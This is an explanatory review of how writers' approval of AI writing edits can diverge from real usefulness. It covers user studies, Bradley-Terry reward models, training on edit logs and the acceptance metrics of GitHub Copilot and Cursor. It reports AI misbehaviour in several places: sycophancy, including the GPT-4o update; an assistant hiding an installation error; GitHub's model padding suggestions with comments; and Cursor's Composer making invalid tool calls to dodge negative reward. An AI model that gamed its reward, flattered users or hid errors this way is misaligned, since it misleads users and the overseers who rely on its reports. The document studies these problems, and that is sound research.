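Writers should be well placed to judge whether a text sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to choose writing tasks where their personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Participants wrote some of these alone. For the others, they supplied a few details, received an AI draft of about 150 words and edited it to sound like themselves.

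The researchers measured style with a model trained to recognise texts by the same author. Editing moved the AI's drafts towards the person's unaided style (g = 0.55) and away from the style of AI text (g = −0.41). But the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the person's own writing, by a margin of 1.43 on the same measure. Even so, the participants rated the edited drafts as just as typical of their style as the pieces they had written alone (g = 0.01), and 58 of the 81 said they would want to work this way in future. Twenty would rather write alone, and three would use the AI's draft as it was.

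The software's measurements don't necessarily show that the writers were wrong. One participant changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Edits like that may be most of what people mean by sounding like themselves, while the software may give weight to habits they have never noticed or cared about. Nobody wrote the same piece both with and without help, so the software had to compare different pieces, such as an edited eulogy and unaided wedding vows. Some of the distance it measured may come from the difference in occasion.

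The writers' ratings correlated only weakly with the software's measurements (0.244, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Neither measures what the audience would think. The participants had invented the details to protect their privacy, and nobody received the letters or heard the vows. A husband or wife would probably be a better judge of the vows than the software, and perhaps than the writer.

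### Faults that people do notice

People don't always approve of writing that reads smoothly. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) had three models from 2024 suggest improvements to documents and then make them, in ten rounds of five edits. After each round, annotators compared the new version with the original. Other ratings measured whether the model had carried out each suggestion.

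Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out its suggestions most accurately, but it also added by far the most text, and annotators liked its documents least. Across all three models, ratings tended to be lower when insertions were larger and higher when deletions were larger. Accuracy had no detectable relation to how much text the models inserted, so the annotators seem to have disliked even competent additions when the documents didn't need them.

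Experienced editors seem to share this taste. When Gooding and colleagues asked expert editors for suggestions, the editors often proposed removing, replacing or rewriting something, whereas the models mostly suggested additions. A developer who trained on ratings like these might well get a more concise assistant.

However, these annotators judged whole documents, where padding is much easier to see than when a writer accepts one extra sentence at a time. They had not written the documents themselves, so they had no attachment to the text and could only guess its purpose. They also differed widely in how many suggestions they liked. Their ratings were the only measure of whether a document had improved, so we can't tell from the study whether the shorter versions served readers better or were just more pleasant to rate.

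*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) collected ratings from both writers and their peers. Participants wrote replies intended to calm hostile exchanges online, with and without an AI tool in their browser. They rated the tool favourably, and their peers also gave the assisted replies higher average marks on all five criteria, with the largest gain in empathy. With only 30 replies of each kind, though, the differences in marks could be due to chance.

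### Extra effort that does not improve the text

Making people work harder doesn't reliably help, even though the experiment with the panels might suggest that assistants should do so, as might the classroom experiment in which students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* that extra effort wasn't reliably useful to 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap.

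The employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. Half the pairs used Microsoft's Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. An AI grader gave the plans from the pairs who met by video an average of 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the pairs who worked freely. In the video group, 71 of 97 pairs finished a plan, compared with 93 of 97 in the other group.

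The employees' ratings hardly reflected this apparently large drop in quality. Pairs who followed the procedure rated the experience at 3.50 out of 5 and Copilot's helpfulness at 3.77. The other pairs gave 3.38 and 3.84, and both differences could easily be chance. In the experiment with the panels, by contrast, approval fell while quality rose. A developer who saw only the ratings would have picked the wrong version in the panel experiment and had no reason to pick either version in this one.

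Several things besides the procedure itself could explain the result. All the pairs who worked freely did so in the morning, and all the others worked in the afternoon, when people may have been tired. The grader favoured long documents, and the pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, while the others wrote 454. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Of the 165 people who described what happened, 77 were unable to meet their partner and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. The pairs who followed the procedure still scored below those who worked freely, but they were not a random selection. The study was also not preregistered.

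A second task that day gave people more to think about without imposing a procedure. Employees who had just learned to treat AI as a "thought partner" scored 18.1 out of 20 on an individual document, against 17.3 for those who had received ordinary training, but more than half of the thought-partner group handed in nothing. The difference could be due to chance, and about two-thirds of all the documents got full marks, which left little room for improvement. The thought-partner group produced more perfect scores, but the researchers decided to count those only after seeing the results.

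In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 198 people write two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them after feedback from an AI. Some people used a version that put accuracy above agreement, some used one of two flattering versions, and the rest used a version that responded in the model's usual manner. None of the versions could write the emails for them.

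People who got the frank version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for those who got the mildly flattering one, but their final emails were no better. All four groups improved by roughly a quarter to a third of a point on a five-point scale, as graded by an AI, and the differences in final quality were no larger than chance would produce. Most people can probably write a complaint about headphones without much help, so frank feedback might matter more for a harder task. In a separate experiment, 200 other people discussed politics with the same four versions and rated the frank one as less respectful and less satisfying than the rest. We don't know whether the email writers felt the same way.

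*Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) reports a similar result for student essays in a computing course. In the last phase of the course, students followed a structured procedure for working with AI. They checked and changed much of what it gave them, but using it brought no detectable gain in marks. The average was already about 14.8 out of 16. The students had also used AI mainly for grammar and style, while most of the marks were for reasoning and evidence, so much of their checking and editing may have gone into things that earned few marks.

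Extra work does not always annoy people. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) tested a tool that asks people questions about a character they are interpreting but leaves all the writing to them. They reported less mental burden and more motivation than before. Perhaps good questions feel like help with the work rather than more of it, unlike a form to fill in.

These experiments suggest that what writers put their effort into matters. With the panels, writers had to decide who would read the paper and what it should achieve, which the assistant could not have known. The Gap employees put much of their effort into trying to arrange a call. The email writers already knew what they wanted from the shop. This explanation fits the results, but the tasks were so different that others would too.

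### Which studies measured both in the same people

Four of these studies clearly measured approval and outcome in the same writers: Kewenig and colleagues' experiment with the panels, the study of political opinions, the trial of 100 essay writers, and Baumler and colleagues' study of personal style. The small study of online replies appears to have done so too. At Gap, the group measured for approval overlapped with the group measured for outcome, but some people who answered the survey had not finished a document.

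The other evidence is less direct. Naveed and Fain measured satisfaction in one group and writing quality in another. Nobody asked the students who wrote the 86 essays to approve the AI's revisions. Gooding and colleagues' annotators judged other people's documents.

The study of political opinions is the most relevant to what an assistant learns from its users, because its writers chose between two particular texts, as people do when they accept or reject an edit. Kewenig and colleagues and Farach and colleagues asked about the tool or the experience as a whole. They also compared group averages, so their results don't show whether the individuals who liked the assistant least were the ones whose writing improved most. Baumler and colleagues compared each person's ratings with measurements of each text, and found that writers' approval was a weak guide to the result, but better than none.

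## How choices become a training signal and what they leave out

Companies have extensive data on what writers approve, but they must turn those choices into numbers before training an assistant on them.

### From choices to scores

Most developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, r, and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one option over the other:

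P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two texts have the same score, people choose each half the time. If one text scores 1 point higher, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, they choose it 95% of the time.

A developer works backwards from choices to scores. In the invented example of the charity's grant proposal, 70 of 100 writers chose Edit A, which claimed "clear gains in reading", over Edit B, which mentioned the two schools and marked where a figure was missing. The gap in scores that best fits those choices is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The choices determine only this gap, so scores of 10.85 and 10 fit them as well as 0.85 and 0. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that adding the same number to every score changes none of the predictions.

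Developers adjust the reward model until the gaps between its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. They can't just count votes, because two writers rarely see the same pair of sentences.

The Bradley-Terry model treats a split vote as a measure of how strongly people feel. If 70 writers would never accept B and 30 would never accept A, the gap between the two scores is 0.85, the same as if all 100 writers leaned towards A and picked B three times out of ten.

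### Three ways to learn from a revision

When a writer corrects a draft, the log contains more than a choice between two texts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train on such logs. Each record contains the context x (the request and whatever else the assistant could see), the assistant's draft y, and the user's revised version y', which is the same as y if the user changes nothing. In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant writes y in context x, and π₀ is the same probability before training.

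The simplest is to imitate the revision, by making the user's version as likely as possible:

maximise the average of log π(y' | x)

A developer can also treat the record as a comparison that y' won and y lost. Misra and colleagues do this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model:

maximise the average of log σ( τ log[π(y' | x) / π₀(y' | x)] − τ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] )

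The first ratio measures how much more likely training has made the revision, and the second does the same for the draft. The formula rewards the assistant for moving towards the revision and away from the draft. The number τ sets how strongly the method holds the assistant to its original behaviour.

The remaining option uses only the edit cost. The developer trains a model, f, to predict how much users will change a given draft, and then trains the assistant to write drafts with a low predicted cost:

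minimise the average of f(x, y) + τ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second term penalises the assistant for drifting from its starting point, and τ is the regularisation strength. The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(−f(x, y)/τ)

Each text starts with its original probability and loses some of it for every bit of editing it is likely to need. The smaller τ is, the more the editing counts. (Papers differ in their notation. Misra and colleagues write β for this strength, while Shapira and colleagues write β for its inverse.)

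Imitation works well if users fix everything, because each revision is then a finished example. If they fix only one or two things, the assistant learns to write partly corrected drafts. Misra and colleagues prove a limit on imitation's error, part of which does not shrink as the developer collects more records. That part depends on how far the original assistant was from the ideal and how often users revise a draft all the way to the ideal text.

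Learning from the comparison requires less of users, since y' only has to be better than y. But the records must cover the kinds of text the trained assistant might write. Predicting edit cost should work best when the cost follows a simple pattern and the original assistant already writes good drafts fairly often. Misra and colleagues analysed this method mathematically but did not test it, because their version is hard to implement.

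They also tried two combinations. One trains a single assistant on the sum of the formulas for imitation and comparison. The other trains several assistants and picks among them during use. It tries each one, keeps a running average of how much users edit each one's drafts, and increasingly uses the one with the lowest average while occasionally checking the others.

In the experiments, a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and a larger one (Qwen 3 32B) simulated a user with a hidden list of preferences such as "bullet points" or "brief". A thorough version of this user revised drafts to match every preference on the list, while a partial version revised them to match only some. After training, each assistant did 200 new tasks for the thorough user. The table gives the average edit cost relative to draft length (lower is better).

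| Method | Summaries, thorough revisions | Summaries, partial revisions | Emails, thorough revisions | Emails, partial revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both formulas added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Picking during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicted, imitation did much worse on summaries when the training data came from the partial user. Comparison did best on emails, but when the revisions were thorough, it made summaries worse than no training did. It also tended to repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring.

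Picking during use was never the best method, but it never did badly. Its worst gap from the best method averaged 0.159, compared with 0.161 for adding the formulas and 0.577 for imitation. Three runs per setting are too few to distinguish the first two. A developer who doesn't know how carefully users revise has good reason to combine methods, but these results don't show which way of combining them is best.

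Edit cost was also the only score in these tests. They show which assistant's drafts the simulated user changed least, but they did not measure whether the resulting emails or summaries were good.

### PRELUDE and its critics

Misra and colleagues took their two tasks from PRELUDE, a framework that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. After each revision, a language model wrote a guess at what the user wanted, and the assistant received that guess along with later requests. Gao and colleagues chose this instead of retraining the assistant, which would be expensive for every user and might undo the effects of safety testing. Users could also read and correct the guess. Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, looked up the guesses from the most similar earlier tasks and merged them into one description. The aim was to minimize the total edit cost over 200 tasks.

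GPT-4 played the user and revised a draft only after deciding that the draft did not meet the hidden preferences. Gao and colleagues added this check because GPT-4 always changed something when they only asked it to revise, even if the draft was already satisfactory.

A year later, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) criticised PRELUDE's measures in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. They gave assistants different portions of the true preferences and checked whether those given more needed less editing. The correlation was −0.43, where −1 would mean a perfect match between more preferences and less editing. Two drafts written to the same preferences could differ a lot in edit distance, since there are many ways to write a brief summary in bullet points.

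They also objected that every draft the user leaves unedited gets a perfect score. A draft that meets 65% of a user's preferences may score the same as one that meets them all, so the assistant gets no signal to improve. People who revise a draft also produce text that resembles it, so the records partly reflect how the assistant writes. Bhat and colleagues saw a similar influence on writers, who typed more about a topic after seeing suggestions on it.

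Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues proposed a replacement, PLUME, in which the user and the assistant write the text separately. This removes the assistant's influence on the user and lets a language model judge the assistant's draft on each preference. Those judgements correlated at 0.73 with how well the assistant had understood the preferences, compared with −0.11 for edit distance. But PLUME's users were also simulated, and real people use a writing assistant to avoid writing everything themselves.

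### Whether revisions move towards the ideal text

To prove their results, Misra and colleagues had to assume something about how people revise. Let q(y → y') be the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y'. Their main assumption, which they call the balance equation, is:

q(y → y') / q(y' → y) = ideal(y') / ideal(y)

Here ideal(y) is the probability that the ideal assistant would write y. If it would write y' three times as often as y, users are three times as likely to change y into y' as to change y' into y. The researchers also assume that users have at least a small chance, γ, of going straight from any draft to the best text. Each round of revision then removes at least a fraction γ of the remaining distance to the ideal. If γ is 0.1, ten rounds leave at most about 35% of the original distance.

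If the balance equation holds, revisions also fit the Bradley-Terry model, and a text scores higher the less editing it is expected to need. This justifies treating a revision as a comparison between two texts.

The assumption is weaker than it sounds, because Misra and colleagues define the ideal assistant as the solution given earlier, which is the original assistant reweighted towards texts that users edit less. So the assumption means only that people revise a text towards something they would leave alone. That is usually true, since most people stop revising when they are content. To conclude that the text is useful, we must also assume that people change whatever makes a text less useful.

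That assumption is reasonable for the preferences in these experiments, since anyone can see whether a summary has bullet points. It is less reasonable for facts. Suppose the assistant writes that the charity's pilot covered twelve schools, when it covered two, and the writer doesn't notice. The writer changes nothing, so y' equals y and the edit cost is zero. Imitation then makes the false sentence more likely, and a model of edit cost gives it the best possible score. The comparison method learns nothing from the record, because the two ratios in its formula are identical and cancel out.

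If the writer notices the error and types "two", the edit counts against the draft. Training to minimise edits therefore favours hidden errors over obvious ones. This is a problem because evaluators recognise fewer errors in fluent text.

Edit cost can even penalise an assistant for flagging information it doesn't have. Edit A needs no changes if the writer is happy with it. Edit B contains the placeholder "[figure missing]", which anyone using the edit must replace. Replacing it with "12%" counts as two word changes in a 14-word sentence, an edit cost of 0.14. An assistant that learned to avoid this penalty would stop pointing out missing figures.

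Imitating the corrected sentence could be worse. The next charity to ask for help might get a draft with "12%" in it, although the assistant has no results from that charity's pilot. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found this problem in medicine, where doctors correct notes that an AI has drafted from their conversations with patients. Using data from 30,000 such encounters, they estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that the model did not have. This improves the note, but a model that learns to write such notes from the same inputs has to make up the results.

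The real notes are private, so the researchers tested this with 5,821 hospital stays from a public dataset. Three small models summarised each stay, and GPT-5.5 revised the summaries to match what a clinician had written. Training on these revisions helped the models cover more of what clinicians consider important, but it made them less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for one model, 2.92 to 1.95 for another and 2.32 to 2.14 for the third.

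Jeong and colleagues then removed the unsupported additions from the revisions before training. The models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of ten stays. In eight cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the summary from the model trained on unfiltered revisions. In nine cases, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered revisions at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

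Ten stays is a small sample, and the revisions were partly artificial. Some additions may also have looked unsupported only because the dataset lacked the relevant notes. Still, the result suggests that a developer should check whether the assistant could have known what the user added. For a grant proposal, the assistant would then learn from the writer's change of tone but not from the 12%. This check doesn't help with errors the writer missed, because there is no edit to examine.

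### What choices cannot reveal

A missed error is one case of a more general problem, which a little algebra makes clear. Let a be the immediate value of an edit to the writer, such as the effort it saves, and let l be its later value, such as a better chance of getting the grant. The edit's full value is a + l. The writer can't observe l when choosing and has to rely on a forecast of it, m. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, then:

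P(A over B) = σ( [a(A) + m(A)] − [a(B) + m(B)] )

A reward model trained on these choices learns a + m, give or take a constant. The developer wanted a + l. The difference is:

(a + l) − (a + m) = l − m

The later value, l, does not appear in the formula for the choice, so the same 70 writers would have picked Edit A whether the reviewers went on to love it or hate it. The margin of error on that 70% is about 9 percentage points with 100 choices and about 0.1 with a million. More choices therefore let the developer measure a + m more precisely, but they give no information about l − m, the error in the writer's forecast.

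Choices at the moment of the edit also don't separate a from m. The same logs, with the same gap of 0.85, could come from writers who found A more pleasant by 0.85 and mistakenly thought the reviewers wouldn't care. They could equally come from writers who found A more pleasant by 1.35 and correctly expected B to do better with reviewers by 0.5, but accepted the trade-off.

The error is often harmless. If writers overestimate every option by the same amount, the mistake cancels, because only gaps between scores matter. Random individual mistakes also tend to average out over many writers, so they make the vote look closer than it should but don't change the winner. Harm comes from mistakes that many writers share and that favour one kind of text, such as taking a confident sentence for a well-supported one. Even then, the worse edit wins only if the shared mistake outweighs the real difference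 in value.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a related result for people who see only part of what an AI did. In one example, an assistant tries to install some software, the installation fails, and the assistant hides the error message. The user sees no error and rates the assistant highly. Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the assistant whose results people believe are best, even if another assistant's results are better. Their proof assumes that people choose sensibly given their beliefs, so real choices could be worse. Much the same reasoning applies to a writer, who has to choose before seeing the reviewer's reaction.

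Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, are more optimistic. They too assume that people judge a course of events by its value so far plus a forecast of the value to come. They prove that, under certain conditions, enough varied choices reveal a person's goals even if those forecasts are wrong.

They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so the two made different choices. After about 15,000 comparisons, the method had recovered roughly the same goal from both. It could do this because the comparisons covered the whole grid, including the corner itself, so it did not have to guess the value of arriving there from people's forecasts. Comparisons between paths that ended in the same square sped up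 learning, because the forecasts then cancelled out.

The equivalent for writing would be to show people two complete histories, each with an edit and the reviewers' verdict, and ask which they prefer. Some researchers collect ratings after showing people simulated outcomes. Ordinary logs don't contain these comparisons, because every record stops at the edit. And a developer who learned from such comparisons that the charity wants the grant would still need information from reviewers to find out which edit helps to win it.

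### How training enlarges a small majority

The 70 to 30 vote for Edit A doesn't necessarily produce an assistant that writes A 70% of the time. Reviewers gave proposals an average score of 5.8 with A and 6.4 with B, so if the assistant is equally likely to write either edit before training, the expected score is 6.10. Training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.85/τ), where τ is again the regularisation strength.

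| | Share of drafts with Edit A | Expected reviewer score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 6.10 |
| τ = 1 | 70% | 5.98 |
| τ = 0.25 | 97% | 5.82 |

At a strength of 1, the odds of A rise by a factor of 7/3, and the assistant writes A exactly as often as writers chose it. At 0.25, they rise by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The assistant then hardly ever writes B, though 30 in 100 writers still prefer it. If 70 writers had chosen B instead, the same training would have raised the expected score to 6.22 at a strength of 1 and 6.38 at 0.25.

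An assistant can also write several drafts and show the one that the reward model scores highest. With four drafts, at least one contains A about 94% of the time, and the assistant then shows a draft with A. The size of the majority no longer matters, so a vote of 51 to 49 would have the same effect, provided the reward model got the order right.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, training makes a trait more common if the trait tends to go with a high reward among the texts the assistant already writes. The effect is weaker if the assistant rarely writes that way before training. If only 10% of its drafts contained Edit A, training would raise that to 21% at a strength of 1, but to 77% at 0.25.

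They studied agreement with a user's false beliefs. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of candidates led to more agreement. On the rest, which were the majority, it led to more correction.

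Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that people reward agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because they may hold the misconception behind it. If so, this matters a good deal for writing assistants, since the person who accepts an edit nearly always wrote the draft.

### Long-term goals in short records

People often write towards goals that are months away, while a log of edits covers a few minutes of the work. In discussing how to infer people's values from their behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that correctly represents the goal could predict all 100, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would give it a lower score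 than the first system, so a developer choosing by accuracy would keep the system that is wrong about what the person values.

Something similar could happen with a person learning English who rejects polished rewrites in order to practise. A model that wrongly inferred that this person likes clumsy sentences would still predict the next rejection very well.

Most companies have short records of many people, which makes long-term goals harder to see. Steinhardt and Evans compare these records to election polls that ask different people each time. If a candidate gains two points, the polls can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her or 6% did while 4% left. Some services follow the same people for years, but only online. They may record that a student read the course notes every evening but have no record of the exam. Similarly, a writing assistant may have every draft of a job application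 but no record of the interview.

A better model of human behaviour can help developers infer what people want from their choices. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person called Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. By day six, a method that treated Alice as rational apart from random slips assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task. A method that allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present never did. Allowing for this bias might also help a developer interpret the choices of writers who mean to check their references but don't.

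But the developer has to think of the right weakness in advance. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt explains that more data does not correct a model that leaves out something important. His example is a model of drink purchases that omits the weather, which may attribute people's taste for cold drinks to some unrelated detail. A writing assistant's model might omit deadlines. People in a hurry accept bland edits, and a model that leaves out their hurry may interpret those choices as a preference for bland writing.

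Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a careful observer could infer a person's goal from the way they work. The objection is stronger for writing than for most activities, because the purpose is often clear from the document itself. A current assistant can easily recognise a grant proposal and infer what the charity wants, but it would still need evidence about what persuades reviewers.

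They also mention a common view that people's choices reflect their values better when they have thought hard, asked experts or tried the options first. Consistent with this view, students in Tao and colleagues' experiment who had to give reasons rejected more of the flawed suggestions. A developer could therefore give more weight to slower, more deliberate choices. This would reduce the forecasting error only where writers know enough to see the problem.

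### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how these problems can get past a company's tests. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, along with changes involving the model's memory and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model's total reward is a weighted mix of signals, so adding an informative signal can still do harm by diluting a better one.

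OpenAI's standard tests and its trial with users both gave good results. The trial measured ratings, preferences between two answers and how people used the model. Ratings and preferences are both forms of immediate approval, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault that came from training on it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

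The case is good evidence that approval in a trial can mislead a developer about a model's general behaviour. It is weaker evidence that ratings were a cause, because OpenAI said only that they likely played a role and did not publish a test of each change on its own. The case also concerns chat, and OpenAI did not discuss document editing or compare texts that people had written with the old and new versions.

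The closest parallel in writing is probably an assistant that comments on drafts, since a flattering model would praise weak work. But users could see GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. An assistant that had learned to leave the two schools out of grant proposals could continue for much longer, because the charities would be pleased with their drafts and the reviewers would not know what was missing.

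## Measuring usefulness from edit logs

Edit logs often record what users do after they choose a suggestion. If a writer accepts a sentence and deletes it ten minutes later, it was probably less useful than it first looked, and a company can count such deletions without surveying users. The best-documented examples come from assistants that write computer code.

### What a log can measure

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate. If an assistant shows N suggestions and users accept A of them:

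acceptance rate = A / N

In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing*, Alves Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek (2023) used this formula and counted a suggestion as accepted even if the writer later edited or removed it. Sixteen students each wrote two emails. Half had a tool that suggested a few words whenever it had a prediction, and half had a button that produced several sentences on request. The students accepted 54% of the requested text for one email and 63% for the other, but only 35% and 41% of the unprompted suggestions. Yet the students who received unprompted suggestions enjoyed the writing more.

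Eight people per group are too few to compare the tools, and acceptance rates would be hard to compare even with more people because the interfaces are so different. People who press a button for text presumably want some, whereas N for the other tool includes every suggestion that someone ignored while typing.

The next two measures need a waiting time, T. For each accepted suggestion i, let cᵢ be the number of characters the user accepted and kᵢ(T) the number still in the document at time T after acceptance. Then:

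retention at T = Σ kᵢ(T) / Σ cᵢ

later reversal at T = (accepted suggestions that the user has undone or deleted by T) / A

It helps to measure both retention, the share of suggested text that users keep, and how often they delete a whole suggestion. Retention of 60% could mean that users trimmed every suggestion and deleted none, or that they deleted 40% of the suggestions entirely.

In a chat, a company can also count complaints:

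dissatisfied follow-up = (responses that the user follows with a complaint or correction) / (all responses)

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, has a language model read users' replies to decide which are complaints. Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* that a user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, and one who pastes in an error report probably wasn't. This method doesn't count people who give up and leave without replying as dissatisfied.

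### When the measures disagree

Suppose two invented assistants each show 100 suggestions.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 25 |
| Length of each accepted suggestion | 10 characters | 40 characters |
| Text accepted | 400 characters | 1,000 characters |
| Retention | 90% | 60% |
| Text retained | 360 characters | 600 characters |

A company that chose by acceptance rate would keep System 1, and a company that chose by the amount of retained text would keep System 2. The two measures are related as follows:

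retained characters per suggestion shown = acceptance rate × average accepted length × retention

System 1: 0.40 × 10 × 0.90 = 3.6

System 2: 0.25 × 40 × 0.60 = 6.0

Acceptance is only one of the three factors, and a developer can raise it by making suggestions shorter. The first ten characters of a forty-character suggestion are more likely to be right than the whole suggestion, so an assistant that offered the same text in four pieces would probably have a higher acceptance rate.

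System 2 isn't necessarily better, though, because its users deleted 400 characters after accepting them, compared with 40 for System 1. If the harm from each deleted character were more than two-thirds of the benefit from each kept one, System 1 would be more useful. Reading suggestions also takes time. If the rejected suggestions were as long as the accepted ones, System 2's users read nearly seven characters for every one they kept, compared with fewer than three for System 1's users.

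Some evidence also supports measuring usefulness by acceptance alone. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity* matched survey answers from about 2,000 programmers in early 2022 to their logs. GitHub Copilot, which is separate from Microsoft's chat assistants of the same name, suggests code as a programmer types. The logs recorded whether each accepted suggestion was still there after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes, either unchanged or with less than a third of it changed. The acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive people felt than any of these retention measures, and retention generally became a worse predictor as the wait grew longer.

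But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance explained about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. Feeling productive is also a form of approval. The study didn't test whether acceptance was the better predictor of how well the code worked, and ten minutes is often too short to tell.

### GitHub changes its target

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate. In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* explained that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which did not match what programmers said they needed. The company therefore began to optimise for other measures too, including the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. Its new model produced 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and had a 12% higher acceptance rate.

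Both measures rose, so GitHub did not face the dilemma in the invented example. If GitHub counts both per suggestion shown, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in place on average (1.20 / 1.12 ≈ 1.07). The new model also responded 35% faster, which may have led to some acceptances by people who would otherwise have kept typing before the suggestion appeared.

Rewarding longer contributions can lead to padding. An early version of GitHub's model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote overlong suggestions with too many comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect how the program runs. This is an example of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It doesn't say which part of the reward caused the padding. Counting retained characters would do little to prevent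 it, because an unnecessary comment breaks nothing and people can easily leave it in.

In the invented comparison, System 1 could also overtake System 2 by padding its suggestions. Suppose it adds 30 harmless characters to each suggestion, and users accept as many suggestions as before but keep half of the padding. Each accepted suggestion then leaves 9 + 15 = 24 characters, for a total of 960. That is well above System 2's 600, although System 1 has contributed no more useful text than before.

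A developer can also raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. GitHub published figures for three 2025 releases of another Copilot feature, which predicts the programmer's next edit. The May release raised the acceptance rate by 23.2% but showed suggestions 18.8% less often, so the number of accepted suggestions probably stayed about the same (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00). In November the acceptance rate rose by another 26.5% and the feature showed suggestions 24.5% less often, which implies about 4% fewer accepted suggestions. These releases were probably still improvements, since programmers had fewer unwanted suggestions to read and hid suggestions less often. But someone who saw only the acceptance rates might think the feature was making far more of the edits than before.

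### Cursor trains on live responses

Cursor trains its models directly on what users do. For Tab, its tool for suggesting code, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

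0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above one in four. (The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size.) After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. As with GitHub's May release, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw fewer.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for new faults and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

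The company ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users at the same time. The rate at which Composer's edits persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Both gains are modest, and users may have been happier partly because waiting time fell by 10.3%. Still, improvement in both measures is more convincing than in one, because people sometimes keep code they have complained about or delete code they seemed happy with.

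The training also taught Composer two ways to protect its reward without helping users. One involved the tool calls Composer makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

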